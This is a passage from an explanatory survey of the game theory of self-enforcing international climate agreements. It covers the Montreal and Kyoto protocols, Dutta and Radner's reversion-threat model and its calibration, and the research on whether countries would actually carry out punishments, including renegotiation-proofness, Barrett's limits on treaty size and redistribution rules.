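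Some earlier models assumed that countries outside a treaty lose reputation. Finus wrote in 2004 that this assumption seemed almost to imply the larger coalitions those models predicted. The same is true here, because no country leaves a treaty if it would lose enough by leaving. The useful question is how much governments lose by leaving in practice.

### Montreal: a trade ban on outsiders

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the production and use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, chiefly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Article 4 restricts trade with countries that have not joined. As amended in 1990, it required members to ban CFC imports from non-members starting in 1990 and CFC exports to them starting in 1993. It also provided for a ban on imports of products that contain CFCs. The article exempts a non-member if the parties find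 that it fully observes the treaty's limits.

A country outside the treaty still benefited from other countries' cuts, as in the membership game. But it lost access to suppliers and customers, and this loss grew with each country that joined.

Adding a trade ban to Barrett's example shows how much difference this can make. Suppose that trade between any two countries is worth 2,000 to each of them, and that the treaty stops all trade between members and outsiders. When nine countries are members, the tenth still gains 12,600 by not making the cuts, but it now loses 18,000 in trade, so it joins.

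The ban on trade with non-members discourages countries from joining while membership is small. A country that joins three members regains its trade with those three but loses its trade with the six countries still outside. With these numbers, a country gains by joining only if at least six others are already members. The Montreal Protocol guarded against starting with too few members. Under Article 16, it could enter into force only after ratification by at least eleven parties that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals.

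A threat to ban trade is also more credible than a threat to abandon the treaty. In the example, each of the nine members loses 2,000 by banning trade with the tenth country, but would lose 12,800 by abandoning the treaty. Losing 2,000 is still a reason to hesitate, and whether countries would carry out punishments that hurt themselves became a separate research topic in the 2000s.

The same sanction can also deter cheating. In 1992 the parties agreed on a list of possible responses to a member that breaks the rules, one of which is to suspend its rights under the treaty, including its rights to trade. This is close to Barrett's argument that a treaty that can deter countries from staying out can also enforce compliance.

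In 1997 Barrett wrote that nearly every country was a party to the Montreal Protocol and that the most harmful chemicals were being phased out. In 2009 it became the first United Nations treaty that every member state had ratified. The trade rules don't fully explain this success. From 1990 the treaty also had a fund through which richer countries paid for poorer ones to switch to substitutes, and Chander counts these payments among the treaty's distinguishing features. Barrett warned delegates who wanted to copy the Montreal Protocol at Kyoto that they could repeat its success only if the underlying payoffs were as favourable.

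### Kyoto: a penalty that a country could decline

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrial countries for the years 2008 to 2012. Barrett observed soon after its adoption that it resembled the Montreal Protocol in several ways but contained nothing to deter countries from staying out. The United States signed but never ratified it. The other countries kept their coalition together, did not punish the United States, and brought the treaty into force in 2005. They behaved more like the members in Barrett's game than like those in the core approach.

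Kyoto penalized members that exceeded their limits. Under compliance rules that the parties adopted in 2005, 1.3 times a country's excess emissions was deducted from its allowance for the next period. A country that emitted 100 million tonnes too much would have its next allowance cut by 130 million tonnes. It also had to submit a plan for getting back within its limits, and it lost the right to sell emission permits. Over five years, a 30% surcharge is equivalent to about 5.4% a year, so the rule resembled a loan at a moderate interest rate.

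This penalty was hard to enforce. The protocol set no allowances for the period after 2012, and each country had to consent to its own. A country that owed 130 million tonnes could hold out for an allowance 130 million tonnes larger, which would cancel the penalty. It could also refuse any limit for the next period, as Japan and Russia did for other reasons. If it accepted a limit and then failed to make up the tonnes it owed, the only consequence was that it would owe more on the same terms. Under Article 18, binding penalties required an amendment, which the parties never adopted.

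A country could also withdraw under Article 27 by giving a year's notice, and Canada did. It had promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but they were well above that level. The government announced its withdrawal in December 2011, and its environment minister said that staying in would mean spending about 14 billion Canadian dollars on permits from abroad. The United Nations received the formal notice on 15 December, and the withdrawal took effect a year later, sixteen days before the end of the period in which the limits applied. No one could yet calculate Canada's final shortfall, so the deduction never applied to it.

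Grabisch and colleagues mention Canada's exit as evidence that countries do leave agreements they have signed. The exit also bears on the size of their cost of leaving, because the Canadian government did not think that avoiding any damage it expected to its reputation was worth 14 billion dollars.

A country that stayed in would have had little to fear either, because the amendment that set allowances for the second period, from 2013 to 2020, did not enter into force until 31 December 2020, the day the period ended.

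## 2000–2009: a treaty that is efficient and self-enforcing on paper

A country that refused Kyoto's penalty faced no further punishment. While governments were still negotiating that penalty, the economists Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner were studying a treaty with a blunter one, under which all countries go back to business as usual if any country exceeds its limit. They first wrote up their analysis in 2000, published a short account in 2004 as *Self-enforcing climate-change treaties*, and set out the theorems and numbers in their 2009 article.

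Their main result is that patient countries can sustain the efficient limit by this threat alone. This holds only if every country takes part and governments respond to past breaches, so the strategies are not Markov.

### The game

In each period a country chooses its emissions, a. Total emissions A add to the stock, of which a share σ survives into the next period. The country's payoff for the period is

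h(a) − c × stock

Here h(a) is roughly the national income the country would have at emissions a if there were no climate damage. As emissions rise, it grows more and more slowly, peaks and then falls. Damage is proportional to the stock, and c is the damage each unit of the stock does to the country in one period. Countries can differ in h and c but share a discount factor δ.

A unit emitted today joins the stock, and starts to do damage, next period. Valued from then, its lifetime cost to the country is

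w = c/(1 − δσ)

and valued from today it is δw. (The similar formula used earlier, d/(1 − δσ), has no extra δ because it counts damage from the period of the emission itself.)

The business-as-usual rate is the one at which the gain from one more unit, h′(a), equals δw. If all countries are weighted equally, the efficient rate is the one at which h′(a) equals δ times the sum of all countries' w.

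Because damage is proportional to the stock, one more unit does the same harm at any stock level, so the stock appears in neither condition. Each country therefore emits at a constant rate forever under both business as usual and the efficient plan.

Proportional damage also takes the past out of the problem. If each unit's lifetime damage is charged to the period in which somebody emits it, a country's total payoff becomes

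−w × initial stock + the discounted sum of h(a) − δwA over all periods

No country can change the first term, and the rest is the same one-period game repeated. Hubmer's (2013) master's thesis, *Self-enforcing climate change treaties*, showed that the full game is strategically equivalent to this repeated game. A government that inherits more greenhouse gas in the atmosphere is worse off, but it has the same reasons to keep or break a treaty.

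### The constraint under the reversion threat

Suppose a treaty gives every country a constant emission rate below its business-as-usual rate. A country that breaks the treaty does best by emitting at its business-as-usual rate, whatever the others are doing. The others notice after one period, and then they all return to business as usual.

Compliance costs the country something in every period, namely the income from the emissions it gives up, minus the damage those emissions would have done to itself. Call this the sacrifice. In return it avoids the damage that the other countries' extra emissions would have done to it, which is δw times the amount by which the others have cut. Call this the reward. A country that cheats saves the sacrifice from today onwards and loses the reward from the next period onwards. It therefore complies if

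sacrifice ≤ δ × reward

This is Dutta and Radner's incentive constraint with its terms rearranged.

Countries can therefore always sustain some cut, however impatient they are. Just below business as usual, a country loses almost nothing by giving up a unit of emissions, because it was nearly indifferent to emitting that unit. But if all countries give up a unit, each gains from all the others' cuts. Dutta and Radner prove that the lowest sustainable emissions lie below business as usual for every country at every discount factor.

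They also prove that the efficient rates themselves become sustainable once δ exceeds some value below 1. The proof requires the efficient plan to leave every country better off than business as usual. A plan that maximises the total does not always do this when countries differ.

### A threshold of one half

A special case that Dutta and Radner do not work through shows how patient countries have to be. It has N identical countries with h(a) = a − a²/2, so one more unit of emissions brings a country 1 − a. Each unit does lifetime damage k = δw to each country.

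Under business as usual each country emits 1 − k. The efficient rate is 1 − Nk, if that is above zero, so the treaty requires each country to cut by (N − 1)k. A country's sacrifice is the net loss from its own cut, which is ½(N − 1)²k². Its reward is the gain from the cuts of the other N − 1 countries. Each of them cuts by (N − 1)k, and each unit they cut is worth k to it, so the reward is (N − 1)²k². With k = 0.05 the numbers are as follows.

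| Countries | Business-as-usual rate | Efficient rate | Sacrifice per period | Reward per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.00125 | 0.0025 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.10125 | 0.2025 |
| 19 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.405 | 0.81 |

The sacrifice is half the reward in every row, so the efficient rate is self-enforcing exactly when δ is at least 1/2, regardless of the number of countries, the damage c or the persistence σ.

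The half comes from the cost of the cuts. The first unit a country cuts costs it almost nothing, while the last has a net cost equal to the harm that unit would have done to all the other countries combined. The average net cost per unit is therefore half the harm the others avoid, and when countries are identical, each gains as much from the others' cuts as they gain from its own. A longer-lasting pollutant raises k, which increases the efficient cut and the reward in the same proportion, so by this test a harm that lasts for centuries is no harder to contain than one that fades within a year.

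Harstad arrives at the same threshold in a simple repeated game in which cost also rises with the square of the contribution. The threshold depends on the cost curve. If the net cost of a cut rose with its cube, the sacrifice would be a third of the reward and the threshold would be 1/3. If the first units cost nearly as much as the last, the threshold would be close to 1. If damage is so great that the efficient rate is zero, a δ of 1/2 is still enough, and a lower one sometimes suffices.

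If the others need L years to notice and respond, the condition becomes δᴸ ≥ 1/2, as in the earlier two-country example, where δ is now the yearly factor. At δ = 0.97, the longest lag that meets this condition is about 22.8 years. It is about 138 years at δ = 0.995 and 6.6 years at δ = 0.90.

These numbers are very generous because the example assumes that countries are identical and never grow, that they can measure emissions exactly, and that governments make no mistakes. It also assumes that a cheater gains only a small, steady flow of extra income, all of which the others could take back later by responding in kind.

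The same algebra also works for countries that differ, as long as the net cost of each country's cut still rises with its square. Let s be a country's share of world damage and z its share of the world's cuts under the efficient plan. It complies if

(1 − s) × z/2 ≤ δ × s × (1 − z)

At δ = 0.97, a country that makes 10% of the cuts will comply only if it suffers at least 5.4% of the damage. If it suffers less than 5.3%, no amount of patience will make it comply, because it would be better off if everyone went back to business as usual. The extra condition in the theorem excludes this case.

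### What the numbers looked like in 1998

Dutta and Radner took their numbers from a larger study by Sangwon Park, which sorts 184 countries into eight regions. The base year is 1998 and the damage estimates come from Samuel Fankhauser's *Valuing Climate Change* (1995). The table gives emissions in billions of tonnes of carbon a year. "Lowest sustainable" means the lowest level of emissions that the threat of reversion can support.

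| Region | Business as usual | Efficient, δ = 0.97 | Lowest sustainable, δ = 0.97 | Efficient, δ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.50 | 1.36 | 1.22 | 1.15 |
| Western Europe | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Other high income | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Eastern Europe | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Middle income | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Lower middle income | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
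| China | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Lower income | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| World | 6.18 | 4.93 | 4.36 | 3.76 |

At δ = 0.97, the efficient plan cuts world emissions by 20%, and the threat could support a cut of 29%. The extra cuts would cost more than they save, but they show how far the threat exceeds what is needed to enforce the efficient plan in most regions. The efficient cuts are 8 or 9% in the rich regions and 34% in China. Dutta and Radner put the cut that Kyoto required of the developed economies at 5%.

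Eastern Europe is the exception, because the threat can hold its emissions only to 0.54 billion tonnes, while the efficient plan would bring them down to 0.45 billion. The efficient plan makes cuts where they are cheapest, and Dutta and Radner attribute the region's excess emissions to Soviet-era energy technology. Under the plan, Russia would cut its emissions by 39% and Ukraine by 40%, but the most they would accept is 20% and 19%.

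The efficient plan is not self-enforcing at δ = 0.97, even though the world total of 4.36 is below 4.93, because Eastern Europe would break it. The figure of 0.54 for Eastern Europe assumes that all other regions cut more than the efficient plan requires. If they cut only to their efficient rates, Eastern Europe would gain less from complying and would accept only a limit above 0.54. A treaty without payments would have to give the region a looser limit and accept some loss, or require more expensive cuts elsewhere.

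With δ = 0.995, which gives more weight to later generations, the efficient cut nearly doubles to 39% of world emissions. The cut is 23% for the United States, 62% for China and 64% for Eastern Europe. Raising damages to five times Fankhauser's estimates also increases the efficient cuts, which then range from 56% in Western Europe to 90% in Eastern Europe.

In the base case, with δ = 0.97, the efficient plan cuts world emissions by a fifth, but the gain from cooperation is only 0.11% of income net of climate damage, averaged over the whole future. The gain rises to 1.95% if damage is five times as high. At δ = 0.995 the two figures are 0.68% and 9.02%. The cost of running a treaty, which the model sets at zero, could easily cancel out the base-case gain.

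The calibration also holds the table's business-as-usual emissions constant forever, at 6.18 billion tonnes of carbon a year. The Global Carbon Project projects fossil emissions of 38.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2026, or about 10.4 billion tonnes of carbon, which is nearly 70% higher. This version of the model omits economic growth, which became one of the main subjects of later models.

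### When one country suffers more than the other

To isolate the effect of unequal damage, Dutta and Radner take two countries and shift damage from one to the other while keeping the total the same. The efficient plan depends only on the total, so it stays the same, but the countries' incentives change. The country that now suffers more has more to gain from restraint, though its higher damage also changes how much the punishment would hurt it. They prove that the first effect always outweighs the second, so this country will accept every cut it accepted before and possibly more. The other country will accept less.

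When the countries differ only slightly in how much the harm damages them, the efficient plan is still self-enforcing. Past some point, the country with less at stake would break it, and the best treaty that the threat can support gets steadily worse as the difference grows. In a numerical example with the United States and China, where the United States suffers more, widening the difference in the damage parameter from 0.2 to 0.7 raises China's limit from 0.772 to 0.813 billion tonnes of carbon, lowers the American limit slightly from 1.464 to 1.453, and raises joint emissions by 1.4%. This effect is mild, but the two countries' actual damage estimates were close to begin with. The effect can be larger when a country's stake in the problem is small compared with the cuts it should make, as in Eastern Europe.

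### The harshest punishment

Dutta and Radner also work out the worst punishment that satisfies subgame perfection, which is harsher than permanent business as usual. It has two stages. For one period, the other countries together emit more than they would under business as usual. Then all countries move to constant rates chosen for the benefit of everyone except the cheater, which typically leaves the cheater with a very small quota permanently. If any country fails to do its part in either stage, its own punishment begins in the next period.

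The burst of emissions lasts for one period, but the damage continues while the added gases remain in the atmosphere. The burst also harms the countries that carry it out, and their larger quotas afterwards compensate them. The cheater accepts its small quota because refusing it would trigger another burst. Kyoto also penalized a cheater with a smaller quota, but it had no comparable threat to enforce it.

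The best self-enforcing treaty backed by this threat is still simple. Each country emits at a constant rate below business as usual, and that rate is the efficient one if the discount factor is high enough. Tying the limits to the current stock would not improve the treaty.

Dutta and Radner left the numerical analysis of this punishment to later research, but the example with identical countries gives a rough sense of how effective it is. Suppose all countries respond to a breach by emitting heavily for one period and then returning to the efficient rate, and restart the punishment if any country fails to emit heavily. With ten countries and k = 0.05, a heavy rate of 1.4 per country makes the efficient rate self-enforcing for any δ of at least 1/4, half the earlier threshold. The asymmetric punishment can do at least as well.

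At the heavy rate of 1.4, however, every country would be burning fuel at a loss to its own economy just to add pollution, because income in the example peaks at emissions of 1. Each country would also need enough power stations and factories to reach that rate within a single period, and Hubmer doubts that governments could raise emissions so sharply at short notice. He adds trade to the game so that countries can cut off a cheater's trade instead, and finds conditions under which this supports a better treaty than a burst of emissions does. The Montreal Protocol had also relied on trade restrictions.

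Economists also spent much of the same decade studying whether governments would carry out either punishment.

### The greenhouse trap

In all the treaties described so far, the current stock doesn't affect what countries do. For identical countries, Dutta and Radner also found equilibria in Markov strategies, where each country's emissions depend only on the current stock. If the stock starts below a critical level, countries let it grow to that level and then hold it there. If it starts above that level, they all emit at the business-as-usual rate, and the stock climbs towards its business-as-usual level.

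In the ten-country example, suppose that 1% of the stock decays each year. The stock settles at 950 if each country emits at the business-as-usual rate of 0.95, and at 500 if each emits at the efficient rate of 0.50. If countries are patient enough, they can hold the stock at any level above 500 and up to 855. Each country is deterred from emitting an extra unit because that would push the stock above the chosen level, after which it would drift up to 950.

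The trap holds for any critical level below 855. Once the stock has crossed such a level, a single country cannot bring it back, even by cutting its own emissions to zero, so its best choice is to emit like the rest. The threshold is 855 because natural removal at that stock takes away 8.55 units a year, exactly what the other nine countries emit under business as usual.

From this, Dutta and Radner draw the hopeful conclusion that, however close the world is to the worst outcome, there is an equilibrium in which countries stop the stock from rising much above its current level. With 184 identical countries, the range of possible stopping points would reach 99.5% of the business-as-usual stock. Stopping at the efficient stock requires a stronger condition. Their proof has the stock reach its target within one period, so business-as-usual emissions must be more than 1/(1 − σ) times efficient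 emissions. If 1% of the stock decays each year, that means more than 100 times. In their calibration, business-as-usual emissions are only 1.25 times the efficient level, so the condition would hold only if more than four-fifths of all carbon left the air every year.

The same game has many equilibria, including both the trap and the efficient treaty. Dutta and Radner (2006), in *A game-theoretic approach to global warming*, see this as an opportunity, since some of the equilibria leave every country better off than business as usual. As with Jaakkola and Wagener's thresholds, governments would still have to coordinate on one of them.

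### Seeing who cheats

The theorems on the reversion threat and the harshest punishment assume perfect monitoring, meaning that every country observes all of every other country's past emissions. Harstad points out that the reversion threat requires less information: countries can return to business as usual even if they know only that some country has exceeded the agreed level. In the model they could work this out from the stock, because this year's stock minus the surviving part of last year's equals total emissions. The harshest punishment requires them to know which country it was, since it singles out that country for a smaller quota.

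Harstad also gives the condition for compliance when other countries detect and punish a breach only with probability q. For efficient contributions and permanent punishment, it simplifies to δ ≥ 1/(1 + q). At δ = 0.97, a 3.1% chance of detection each year is enough. If the countries resume cooperation after ten years of punishment, the required chance rises to about 12%. Patient countries can therefore sustain compliance with poor monitoring, as long as it only misses breaches and never reports false ones.

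This condition leaves out false alarms. If natural variation in the carbon cycle looked like cheating in 2% of years, a treaty with a permanent reversion threat would last fifty years on average even if every member complied. Temporary punishments would work better in that case. *Cooperation in the Commons with Unobservable Actions* (Tarui, Mason and colleagues, 2006) models one for a shared resource, such as a fishery, in which no user can see what the others take. Users punish a breach harshly and then forgive it, which makes cooperation subgame-perfect for some ranges of patience, growth, price and number of users. The paper adds that people behave similarly in experiments and in case studies of real commons.

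### Everyone is in the treaty

In Dutta and Radner's model, countries never decide whether to join the treaty. A country that stayed out would be treated like one that cheated, and all the others would give up their limits. The example with ten countries shows how much the result depends on this assumption. The figures below are yearly payoffs, with the lifetime damage from each year's emissions counted in that year.

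| What happens | Each cooperating country | The country outside |
|---|---|---|
| All ten cooperate | 0.125 | – |
| One leaves and nine continue | 0.104 | 0.204 |
| One leaves and all return to business as usual | 0.024 | 0.024 |

As in Barrett's membership game, a country will leave if it expects the other nine to carry on, and each of the nine would lose more than three-quarters of its payoff by disbanding. The dynamic model assumes that they would disband anyway, so it does not remove this problem.

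### A constant rate is not a budget

Dutta and Radner defend the assumption that damage is proportional to the stock of greenhouse gases because it gives simple rules that a government could follow, it allows exact solutions, and economists did not agree on a replacement. They suggest that it may be a fair approximation for the next 50 or 100 years, but concede that it cannot deal with catastrophes or with feedbacks such as methane from thawing permafrost. When Hubmer let damage rise faster than the stock, business-as-usual emissions fell as the stock grew instead of staying constant.

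When a harm is purely cumulative, the theory produces a limit on yearly emissions but not on their total, because it assumes that each tonne does the same harm however much has already been emitted. The formulas still work if nothing fades (σ = 1). The lifetime cost w is then c/(1 − δ), or about 33 years' worth of damage at δ = 0.97. The efficient plan is still a constant yearly rate, but the stock keeps growing indefinitely. At 4.93 billion tonnes of carbon a year, and with warming proportional to cumulative emissions at the rate given earlier, the efficient plan would warm the planet by about 1.0°C per century, compared with about 1.3°C under business as usual.

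A carbon budget, a different kind of limit, makes sense if damage climbs steeply beyond some stock, so that the last tonnes within the budget are much less harmful than the first tonnes outside it. Dutta and Radner describe a 1996 model by Dockner, Long and Sorger that comes closer to this, in which benefits are proportional to emissions and damage rises faster than the stock. In that model, the efficient plan is to move the stock to a target in one step and hold it there, and patient countries can sustain the plan by a threat. If none of the stock decays, however, holding it at the target means using up the whole budget in the first period and emitting nothing after that.

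In the proportional game, the sacrifice and the reward are the same every year, so countries willing to keep a treaty in its first year will keep it in every later year. Under a more gradual budget, countries would have to give up more and more of their remaining emissions as the budget ran down, and the damage from a breach would rise too. Their compliance in the last years before zero would depend on whether the sacrifice or the damage grew faster.

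## 2002–2011: whether countries would carry out the punishments

Dutta and Radner's treaty holds because every country believes that a breach would end it. In the two-country example from the first section, each country gets 2 a year if both restrain and 1 if both emit. If A cheats, it collects 3 for one year and can then propose that both go back to restraining. B gets 2 a year if it agrees and 1 if it carries out the threat to end the treaty, so it will probably agree. If A foresees this, it expects to gain 1 by cheating and lose nothing, so the threat no longer deters it.

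Subgame perfection does not rule out both countries abandoning the punishment together, because it requires only that no country gain by abandoning it alone. Dutta and Radner's harshest punishment has the same weakness, since it begins with a burst of emissions that hurts everyone. A threat to restart AI development that all parties considered dangerous would have it too.

### Weak renegotiation-proofness

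Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, argued that players who can negotiate a good agreement at the start can also renegotiate after a breach. They called an agreement weakly renegotiation-proof if it never requires a punishment that all the parties would rather replace with something else it provides for.

A subgame-perfect equilibrium prescribes how play continues after every possible history, and each continuation gives every player a payoff. The equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof if no continuation gives every player more than some other continuation does. The reversion threat fails this test because restraint gives both countries more than the punishment. Emitting forever passes because it has only one continuation. The test is weak because it compares only the equilibrium's own continuations and ignores better new agreements the players could make.

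Restraint passes the test under a different punishment. If A cheats, A must show restraint for one year while B emits, and then both show restraint again. In that year A gets 0 and B gets 3. B would get only 2 by forgiving A, so it will not agree to cancel the punishment.

Cheating raises A's payoff by 1 in the first year and lowers it by 2 in the next, so A does not gain by cheating if δ is at least 1/2. A must also be willing to accept the punishment. If it refuses to restrain in the punishment year, it gets 1 instead of 0, but the punishment starts again and lowers its payoff by 2 the following year. The condition is again δ ≥ 1/2, as it is for the reversion threat. Farrell and Maskin credit Eric van Damme with showing that in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, players can sustain cooperation at the same discount factors with or without renegotiation.

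Under Farrell and Maskin's general theorem, patient players can sustain an outcome if a suitable punishment exists for each of them. The punishment must hold the offender below its agreed payoff, even when the offender makes its best response, and give the other player at least its agreed payoff. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found an error in the proof and repaired it with slightly stricter conditions. In some games such punishments are hard to find. For example, two firms that compete on price can share the full monopoly profit only if each receives at least almost a third of it.

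### Broad or deep

If every other country punishes a cheater by emitting more, the punishers suffer more when there are many countries than when there are few. Barrett's example with ten countries shows by how much. Each country gains 10 from every unit of emissions that any country cuts, and cutting q units costs a country q²/8. A country acting alone cuts 40 units, while the efficient treaty requires each country to cut 400. The table gives payoffs for a single year. In both punishments, the cheater goes back to cutting 400 units while the punishers cut only 40.

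| What happens | Cheater | Each punisher | Each other member |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten comply | – | – | 20,000 |
| One cheats | 36,200 | – | 16,400 |
| All nine others punish | −12,400 | 7,400 | – |
| Five others punish | 2,000 | 21,800 | 2,000 |

If the other nine countries all punish the breach, each of them loses 12,600 by doing so, and all ten countries would prefer to leave the breach unpunished. With three countries and an efficient cut of 120 each, the two punishers would do equally well whether or not they punished. A treaty enforced this way can therefore have at most three members, the same limit as in Barrett's membership game.

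*A Theory of Full International Cooperation* (Barrett 1999), the published version of Barrett's 1997 paper, presented this as a way to reconcile two ideas. The folk theorems imply that any number of patient countries can cooperate, while the economist Mancur Olson conjectured in 1965 that only a small number can. Barrett proved a version of Olson's conjecture by requiring collective rationality, which means that the countries responsible for a punishment would not jointly prefer to skip it. As in his membership game, a treaty with many members survives only if they gain little from it.

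The argument also bears on a dispute about real treaties. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes wrote in 1995 that treaties rarely authorise sanctions and that states rarely use them, and they attributed compliance to a norm of keeping agreements. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that states comply easily because they avoid demanding treaties. Barrett found that even a perfect compliance norm would not help if the cost of cooperating does not depend on how many countries cooperate, because the norm binds a country only after it has joined and so leaves the limit on membership unchanged.

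A treaty in these models can therefore include many countries or require deep cuts from each, but rarely both. In *Consensus Treaties* (2002), Barrett relaxed the rationality requirement somewhat and let negotiators choose the cuts that maximise the total payoff while keeping every country in. He concluded that countries often do better with a "broad but shallow" treaty than with a "narrow but deep" one.

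### Letting only some countries punish

Barrett's limit depends on all the other members punishing at once. *Regional versus global cooperation for climate control* (Asheim, Froyn and colleagues, 2006) divides identical countries into two regions with separate treaties, and finds that two treaties can sustain more cooperating countries than a single global one. With Barrett's numbers, a single treaty can't sustain four countries, but two treaties can sustain three each, because only the two other members in a region punish a breach there. Six countries then cut 120 each, which closes 24% of the gap to full cooperation instead of 12%.

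A global treaty can use the same idea. Camilla Bretteville Froyn and Jon Hovi showed in 2008 that when each country can only cooperate or defect, a threat of defection by a few countries can be credible and sufficient. In *Renegotiation-Proof Climate Agreements with Full Participation* (2009), Asheim and Holtsmark extended the result to countries that can choose any level of emissions. They proved that an efficient treaty with every country in it can always be weakly renegotiation-proof if countries are patient enough, so negotiators don't have to leave countries out to get deep emissions cuts.

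The last row of the table shows a punishment that can work. For each possible cheater, the treaty names in advance five countries that will cut only 40 for one year. Each of the five gains 1,800 compared with forgiving the breach, so the ten will not agree unanimously to cancel the punishment. The cheater gains 16,200 by cheating and loses 18,000 a year later, so cheating leaves it no better off if δ is at least 0.9. If it refuses to cut 400 during the punishment, it again gains 16,200 and loses 18,000 a year later. The four bystanders have the same incentives as the cheater and comply at the same δ.

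This punishment requires much more patience than the reversion threat, which needs a δ of only 1/2 in the same example. If the punishment lasts as long as the others take to respond, the longest delay that works at a yearly δ of 0.97 is about three and a half years, compared with nearly 23 under the reversion threat. The required δ also rises with the number of countries. With 200 countries, at most 100 can punish without losing from it, and δ must be at least 0.995. More elaborate punishments might need less patience.

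If countries are less patient, the trade-off between breadth and depth returns in a milder form. At δ = 0.75, four punishers can hold all ten countries to cuts of 280 each. These cuts are smaller than the efficient 400 but still achieve 89% of the possible gain, far more than an efficient treaty among three countries.

### Buying off the punishers

Side payments could undo the punishment by five countries. The punishment costs the cheater and the four bystanders 90,000 in total and gives the five punishers only 9,000 in total, so all ten would be better off if the five losers paid each punisher 2,000 to call it off. Weak renegotiation-proofness rules out only changes that everyone prefers within the agreement, and the agreement includes no such payments. But governments that trade emission permits or finance each other's cuts can easily make them.

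Farrell and Maskin proved their results for two players. They were not themselves convinced that the concept was right for larger groups, where some players could renegotiate without the others.

### Redistributing the obligations

A punishment that wastes nothing leaves no surplus with which to buy it off. Heitzig, Lessmann and Zou (2011), in *Self-enforcing strategies to deter free-riding in the climate change mitigation game*, proposed one that keeps the total cut at its efficient level and changes only who makes it. Each country starts with an agreed target. After each period, the treaty sets its obligation for the next one by the rule

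new obligation = target + factor × (own shortfall − average shortfall)

A country's shortfall is the amount by which it missed its latest obligation, and exceeding an obligation earns no credit. The differences between each country's shortfall and the average shortfall add up to zero, so total obligations never change.

Suppose one of Barrett's ten countries falls 50 units short and the factor is 1.1. At the efficient level a unit costs 100 to cut, so the country saves at most 5,000 but loses 500 in benefits, for a gain of at most 4,500. The average shortfall across the ten countries is 5, so next year the country owes an extra 1.1 × (50 − 5) = 49.5 units, which cost it 4,950. Discounted at δ = 0.95 to the year it cheats, that cost is about 4,700, which is more than it gained. The other nine countries each lost 500 from the breach, and each saves 550 the next year because it owes 5.5 fewer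 units.

Because the total cut is already efficient, no alternative can make everyone better off, even with payments, so cancelling the penalty would help the cheater only at the others' expense. Heitzig and colleagues prove that no group of countries can gain by deviating together either, and that small accidental shortfalls cause only small corrections. Their proof requires every country to face the same cost for one more unit of cuts, as it would with an efficient permit market.

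For identical countries, a penalty factor of 1/δ is enough. Kyoto's factor of 1.3 over a five-year period is large enough for any yearly δ above about 0.95. But Kyoto increased the offender's obligation without reducing anyone else's. Heitzig and colleagues point out that total cuts would then exceed the efficient level, giving all countries a reason to renegotiate.

The rule works less well against a country that refuses altogether. If one of the ten made no cuts, the other nine countries' obligations would fall by about 40 units a year. By the eleventh year these would be negative, allowing the nine to emit more than they would with no cuts. The proof allows this to continue without limit and relies on the refusing country eventually finding the damage intolerable. Heitzig and colleagues acknowledge that if emissions or losses have an upper bound, whether the rule deters large shortfalls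 depends on the costs, the benefits and δ. They also assume that the others always expect the offender to comply in the next period, which seems hard to maintain after ten years of refusal.

Both replies to Barrett require better information than the reversion threat does, because countries must know who fell short. Redistribution also requires them to know by how much, and there must be room to shift obligations between countries. When every country's limit is close to zero emissions, the others can get relief only by being allowed to emit again, and the offender can do more than its share only by removing carbon dioxide from the air.

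### Punishing whoever proposes forgiveness

Punishments that hurt everyone may still be credible if countries have reason not to propose forgiveness. *From self-enforcing agreements to self-sustaining norms* (Safronov and Strulovici, 2017) added a negotiation stage to each period of a repeated game, in which one player can propose a new plan and the other can accept or reject it. Suppose two countries, A and B, are both emitting after a breach, and B proposes that they restrain emissions again. A will reject the proposal if rejection leads to a plan that is better for A than restraint. If that plan also leaves B no better off than before, B has no reason to make the proposal.

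In games like the prisoner's dilemma, patient players can then sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure on its own, including bad outcomes, even if they can renegotiate. The same expectations that would make a climate punishment credible could also keep countries emitting when all would prefer to stop. Governments would have to treat an offer to renegotiate after a breach as a further offence, which is hard to imagine among states that meet every year to negotiate.

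### When the harm comes from a stock

Barrett, Asheim's two teams and Heitzig's team all analysed repeated games in which every period is the same and past emissions do not affect later choices. Their results also apply to emissions that accumulate if damage is proportional to the stock, because Hubmer showed that the game is then equivalent to a repeated one. In that case, the 10 that each country gains from a unit of cuts in Barrett's example represents all the future damage that the cut prevents for that country.

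If damage rises faster than the stock, the proofs no longer apply. Different histories can leave different stocks, so a punishment that works after one may be unavailable or ineffective after another. A fair test must compare only plans that start from the same stock, and the punishers must gain at every stock the countries might reach. Heitzig and colleagues expect their rule to still work if its targets follow the efficient path over time, but they did not prove it. They built on a 2010 model by Charles Mason, Stephen Polasky and Nori Tarui. That model does include a stock and keeps total cuts efficient during a punishment, but its punishments are harsh rather than proportionate.

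According to Safronov and Strulovici, Cave found in his 1987 version of the fish war, a fishery model, that there may be no agreement that stays efficient whatever has happened before. Farrell and Maskin report that he settled for a weaker requirement, under which countries avoid a punishment if another would also suffice and leave everyone better off. Countries would also have reason to renegotiate under Jaakkola and Wagener's thresholds.

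Redistribution also does not make up the original shortfall, which is 50 units of cuts in the example, because it only returns total obligations to the target. This is efficient with proportional damage, but under a fixed carbon budget the countries would also have to lower the total emissions they allow themselves in later years.

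## 2006–2017: economic growth, rising damages and emissions that cannot be undone

Under Dutta and Radner's efficient treaty, a country willing to comply in the first year is willing in every later year. That is no longer true if economies grow, if each extra tonne does more harm than the last, or if countries cannot undo their emissions. In each case, countries' patience does less to secure the efficient limit than in the simple model.

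### Growth and the fastest-growing country

Dutta and Radner (2010), in *Capital growth in a global warming model*, asked whether China and India would sign a climate treaty and then keep it. They gave each country a stock of capital, such as factories and machines, that grows at a fixed rate. A country with emissions a and capital K receives, per period,

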